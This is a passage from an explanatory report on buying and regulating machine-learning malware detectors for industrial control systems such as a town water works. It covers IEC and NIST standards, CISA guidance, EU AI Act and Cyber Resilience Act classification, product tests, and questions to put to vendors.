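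The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, and urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself in industrial settings. Their strongest warning is that AI "such as LLMs" (large language models), which can make up plausible facts, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A detector that only outputs a score does not make up sensor readings, although it can still be wrong. The strongest warning would apply if a vendor added a language model that read the alarms and decided whether to stop the chlorine pump.

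The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the OT network to designs that give an AI system access to it. At the water works, a one-way link could send copies of control traffic to a detector outside the network. The vendor could then retrain and replace the model without touching the control network, and an intruder who took over the detector would have no route back to the PLC.

All of the document's guidance is explicitly voluntary. Several companies that sell security products to plants contributed to it, including Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, but its advice to consider simpler tools first does not seem designed to sell their products. The agencies also admit that current international AI standards mostly fit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that plants need.

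### Industrial security and functional safety standards

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It divides responsibility among the plant owner, the companies that install and maintain systems, and the makers of products. Owners split the plant into zones and choose a security level for each, from 1 to 4, according to the attacker they want to withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with large resources.

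The IEC 62443 series requires a control system to be able to prevent, detect and report malicious or unauthorised software. The maker of a computer such as an operator station must also say which protection it has approved for that computer. This can settle whether installing a detector will void a support contract. Either an allowlist or a neural network can meet the malware requirement, and the series sets no minimum recall. A vendor's IEC 62443 certificate may show that the vendor develops software carefully or that its product has certain security functions, but it is not evidence that the product catches malware.

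IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning, and defines the safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants. Both rely on engineers specifying what a function must do and then checking that it does it, but nobody can write such a specification for recognising malware. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. Correcting faults is a different task from detecting malware, but the advice gives an idea of how cautious the field is.

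Both standards address attackers. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, so a plant has to consider attacks like Triton. The plant does not have to buy a malware detector, and the standards set no minimum performance for one. They have more effect on how a detector is integrated, because engineers must show that it cannot interfere with the safety function.

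*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function, from AI that makes the safety decision to AI separated well enough to have no influence. A detector on a passive tap would belong at the no-influence end, unlike one that can stop the pumps. The report also sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods can deal with them. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so a vendor cannot properly claim that a product complies with it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements. It also covers AI that affects safety functions, so it is unlikely to specify a miss rate for an advisory malware detector.

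NIST's SP 800-82, the OT security handbook by Stouffer and colleagues, is free and the most practical of these documents. It adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to industrial plants, but has no procedure for measuring how a machine-learning detector's performance declines over time or for testing whether the detector will work at a new site.

### What CISA's zero-trust guide adds on detection

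The most specific recent advice on detection is in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust means that no user or machine gets access just because of its location on the network, and that defenders assume an intruder is already inside. The guide is for federal agencies, but any plant can use it.

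It describes two ways to look for abnormal behaviour. Baseline detection uses a statistical model of normal activity, as do most learned detectors trained on a plant's own traffic. The learning period has to include every way the plant operates. A baseline recorded at the water works in July might miss how the plant runs in a frost. Specification detection lists what is valid, much as a simple safety system does, and flags everything else.

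CISA calls baseline detection highly effective in OT but gives no miss or false-alarm rates, and the results on new sites and unseen attacks are good reason to doubt the claim. The guide's suggestion to use fixed rules for rare but dangerous events, such as a command that disables a component or switches the main controller, is more convincing. CISA also suggests an alert when one machine sends messages too often, which can expose forged messages even if the manufacturer has never published what the data fields mean.

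The guide is more discouraging about software installed on the devices themselves. Slow equipment, locked devices and warranties are obstacles, and most such products also need a connection to the vendor's servers, which an isolated plant cannot allow. For simple devices, the guide proposes monitoring processor and memory use, new processes and configuration changes instead, since these rarely vary. If a plant installs endpoint software on its computers, a server in a buffer zone can fetch the updates and pass them on.

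A network monitor inside the plant usually does not detect misuse of remote access until the intruder starts sending malicious commands. This supports pairing the monitor with logs from the remote-access system, because an odd login may come days before the first odd command.

The guide also makes the owner responsible for deciding in advance, case by case, whether to stop the process. If intruders have reached a safety system's network, shutting down early may limit the loss to money, but if they have reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may reasonably keep running.

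### Whether the EU AI Act covers a malware detector

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. A recital explains a law's purpose and cannot override its articles, so the articles need checking too.

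*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed some EU requirements in July 2026. It defines a part as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Its list of uses that do not qualify includes convenience and performance optimisation, but not cybersecurity. The exclusion for malware detectors therefore still depends on the recital and how the European Commission interprets it.

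According to the European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that monitors a power grid's network traffic and alerts staff to malware is not high-risk, a reading that favours vendors. The example assumes that the system works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A detector on a passive tap fits that description well, but one inside the PLC's program does not. If a false alarm from the detector inside the PLC could stop the pumps, its failure could endanger people, which is the test in the amended article.

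Detectors that watch the process are harder to classify. The same page treats an AI system that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions such as shutdowns, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. It is hard to see how a vendor would tell these two uses apart. Under the European Commission's general guidance, the provider's stated purpose decides the classification in many cases, and detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to physical harm counts as a safety function. A neural network that compares tank levels with pump commands might therefore be high-risk if its maker sells it as protection against overdosing, but not if its maker sells it as intrusion detection.

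These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the rules on infrastructure apply only if a government has designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large regional supplier but unregulated at a small town's water works, where the pumps may be no better protected.

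Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that the Commission had treated AI-based cybersecurity parts of radio equipment as high-risk, which could have included a detector built into a wireless gateway. Under the July amendment, a product that needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety does not meet one of the conditions for being high-risk. This probably excludes most such gateways from the high-risk category.

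The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover accuracy and robustness, among other things, but they mostly do not apply to malware detectors. A safety engineer could defend this, since a plant should stay safe when an advisory detector fails, but it leaves the buyer without a legal right to the test results.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of the maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers malware detectors. It applies to "products with digital elements", which the text reproduced by Springlex (2024) defines as hardware and software, including components sold separately. The act divides the products it lists as "important" into two classes. Software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware is in class I, while firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems are in class II. Makers of class I products can assess the products themselves if they follow recognised standards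 in full. Class II products need either a suitable certificate or assessment by an outside body.

A file scanner on the site server and a traffic detector on a tap would thus face different checks, even if both used the same kind of neural network. Both sets of checks concern the product's own security: whether it ships with known exploitable flaws, whether its default settings are safe, and how the maker handles vulnerabilities. Makers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, but OT equipment lasts 10 to 15 years. A detector's failure to keep recognising new malware probably doesn't count as a "vulnerability" under the act, so the duty to fix vulnerabilities is unlikely to include retraining.

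Under the July 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not automatically its accuracy requirements.

The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. It did not change the dates in the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rule | Applies from |
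|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: makers report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: requirements for the products themselves | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery rules: matching requirements for high-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

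A buyer cannot tell from the date of purchase which AI Act rules a product has met. Under the amendment, a maker that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older infrastructure systems comply, which may include those at a town-owned water works.

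Pressure for binding rules is growing in the US but does not yet extend to towns. In October, an industry coalition asked CISA for a directive on OT owned by federal agencies (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The coalition pointed to attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from other networks.

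### What product tests measure

Tests by independent organisations could fill part of the gap that the standards leave. The test closest to conditions in a real plant is the 2021 evaluation for industrial control systems by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE re-enacted a Triton attack on laboratory control equipment monitored by products from five vendors. For each step of the attack, MITRE recorded whether each product detected anything and how much detail it reported, from raw data to an alert naming the technique.

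The MITRE evaluation shows an engineer what a product's alarms look like during a serious intrusion, which few other sources do. But the vendors knew in advance which attack MITRE would use, and the steps of one intrusion are not independent tests. MITRE does not rank the products, and the evaluation gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary plant traffic. It took place once, in one laboratory, so it cannot show how a product's performance changes over time or whether it works at another site.

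AV-Test, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs test antivirus products far more often, mostly on Windows. They use recent malware and check for false alarms, mainly on ordinary home and office programs. A product that raises no false alarms in these tests could still quarantine the software used to program a plant's PLCs. AV-Comparatives also reports how much malware some products detect without an internet connection, which matters to plants that isolate their control networks.

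Repeated tests show whether a vendor keeps up with new malware, because the laboratory updates the product each time. A plant that updates twice a year needs to know how an old copy performs. AV-Comparatives used to test this by freezing products and running them against malware that appeared afterwards. In 2018, SE Labs ran a similar test on a 2015 model from Cylance's machine-learning detector and found that it could stop well-known threats that emerged long after it was trained. Cylance commissioned the test and the threats were ordinary Windows malware, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle industrial attacks. But the test shows that a laboratory can evaluate a frozen model of a commercial product, so a buyer can reasonably ask for such a test.

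### Questions to put to a vendor

The nine agencies suggest that the contract require the vendor to explain what its AI features do, list the software components, say where any model runs, and tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give bad advice. They also want the operator to control whether the vendor may train on plant data and under what conditions each AI feature can be switched off. None of these clauses covers detection performance, so the buyer has to add one that does.

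The limit on false alarms is the easiest requirement to put into numbers. If a water utility has 50,000 harmless connections a day and its staff can check two alarms a day, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than 2 ÷ 50,000, or 0.004%. The vendor should state the detector's recall at that rate.

| Question | An answer worth having |
|---|---|
| What does the detector catch that an allowlist and a few fixed rules would miss? | Results for both on the same recordings |
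| At how many plants have you tested it without retraining? | The number of plants, with recall and false alarms for each |
| What is its recall at two false alarms a day on our network? | A figure from a trial here for the alarms, and from dated tests for recall |
| How does it do on malware families you left out of training? | Results by family, including the worst |
| How does a sealed model perform after six and twelve months? | A test on malware found after the sealing date |
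| Does it work as well without a connection to your servers? | Separate offline results |
| Have the makers of our PLCs and workstations approved it? | Written approval for our versions |
| Who decides when a new model goes live, and can we go back? | The plant decides, and keeps the previous version |
| Does any feature use a language model or act by itself? | A list, with a switch for each |
| What intended purpose do your documents state, and which EU class does that put the product in? | The wording itself, and the name of any outside assessor |
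| When do security updates and retraining end? | Two dates, since the law may guarantee only the updates |

Few vendors will be able to answer all of these questions, and a small utility has little power to insist. It could join neighbouring utilities in asking, which would also give the vendor several sites to test on. It could make the final payment depend on a trial in shadow mode, where false alarms, at least, are easy to count.

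A vendor that cannot give a false-alarm rate for any real plant has probably not measured one, and the buyer should look elsewhere. Buyers should not mark a vendor down for declining to promise a recall for purpose-built industrial malware, because it could not accurately promise one.
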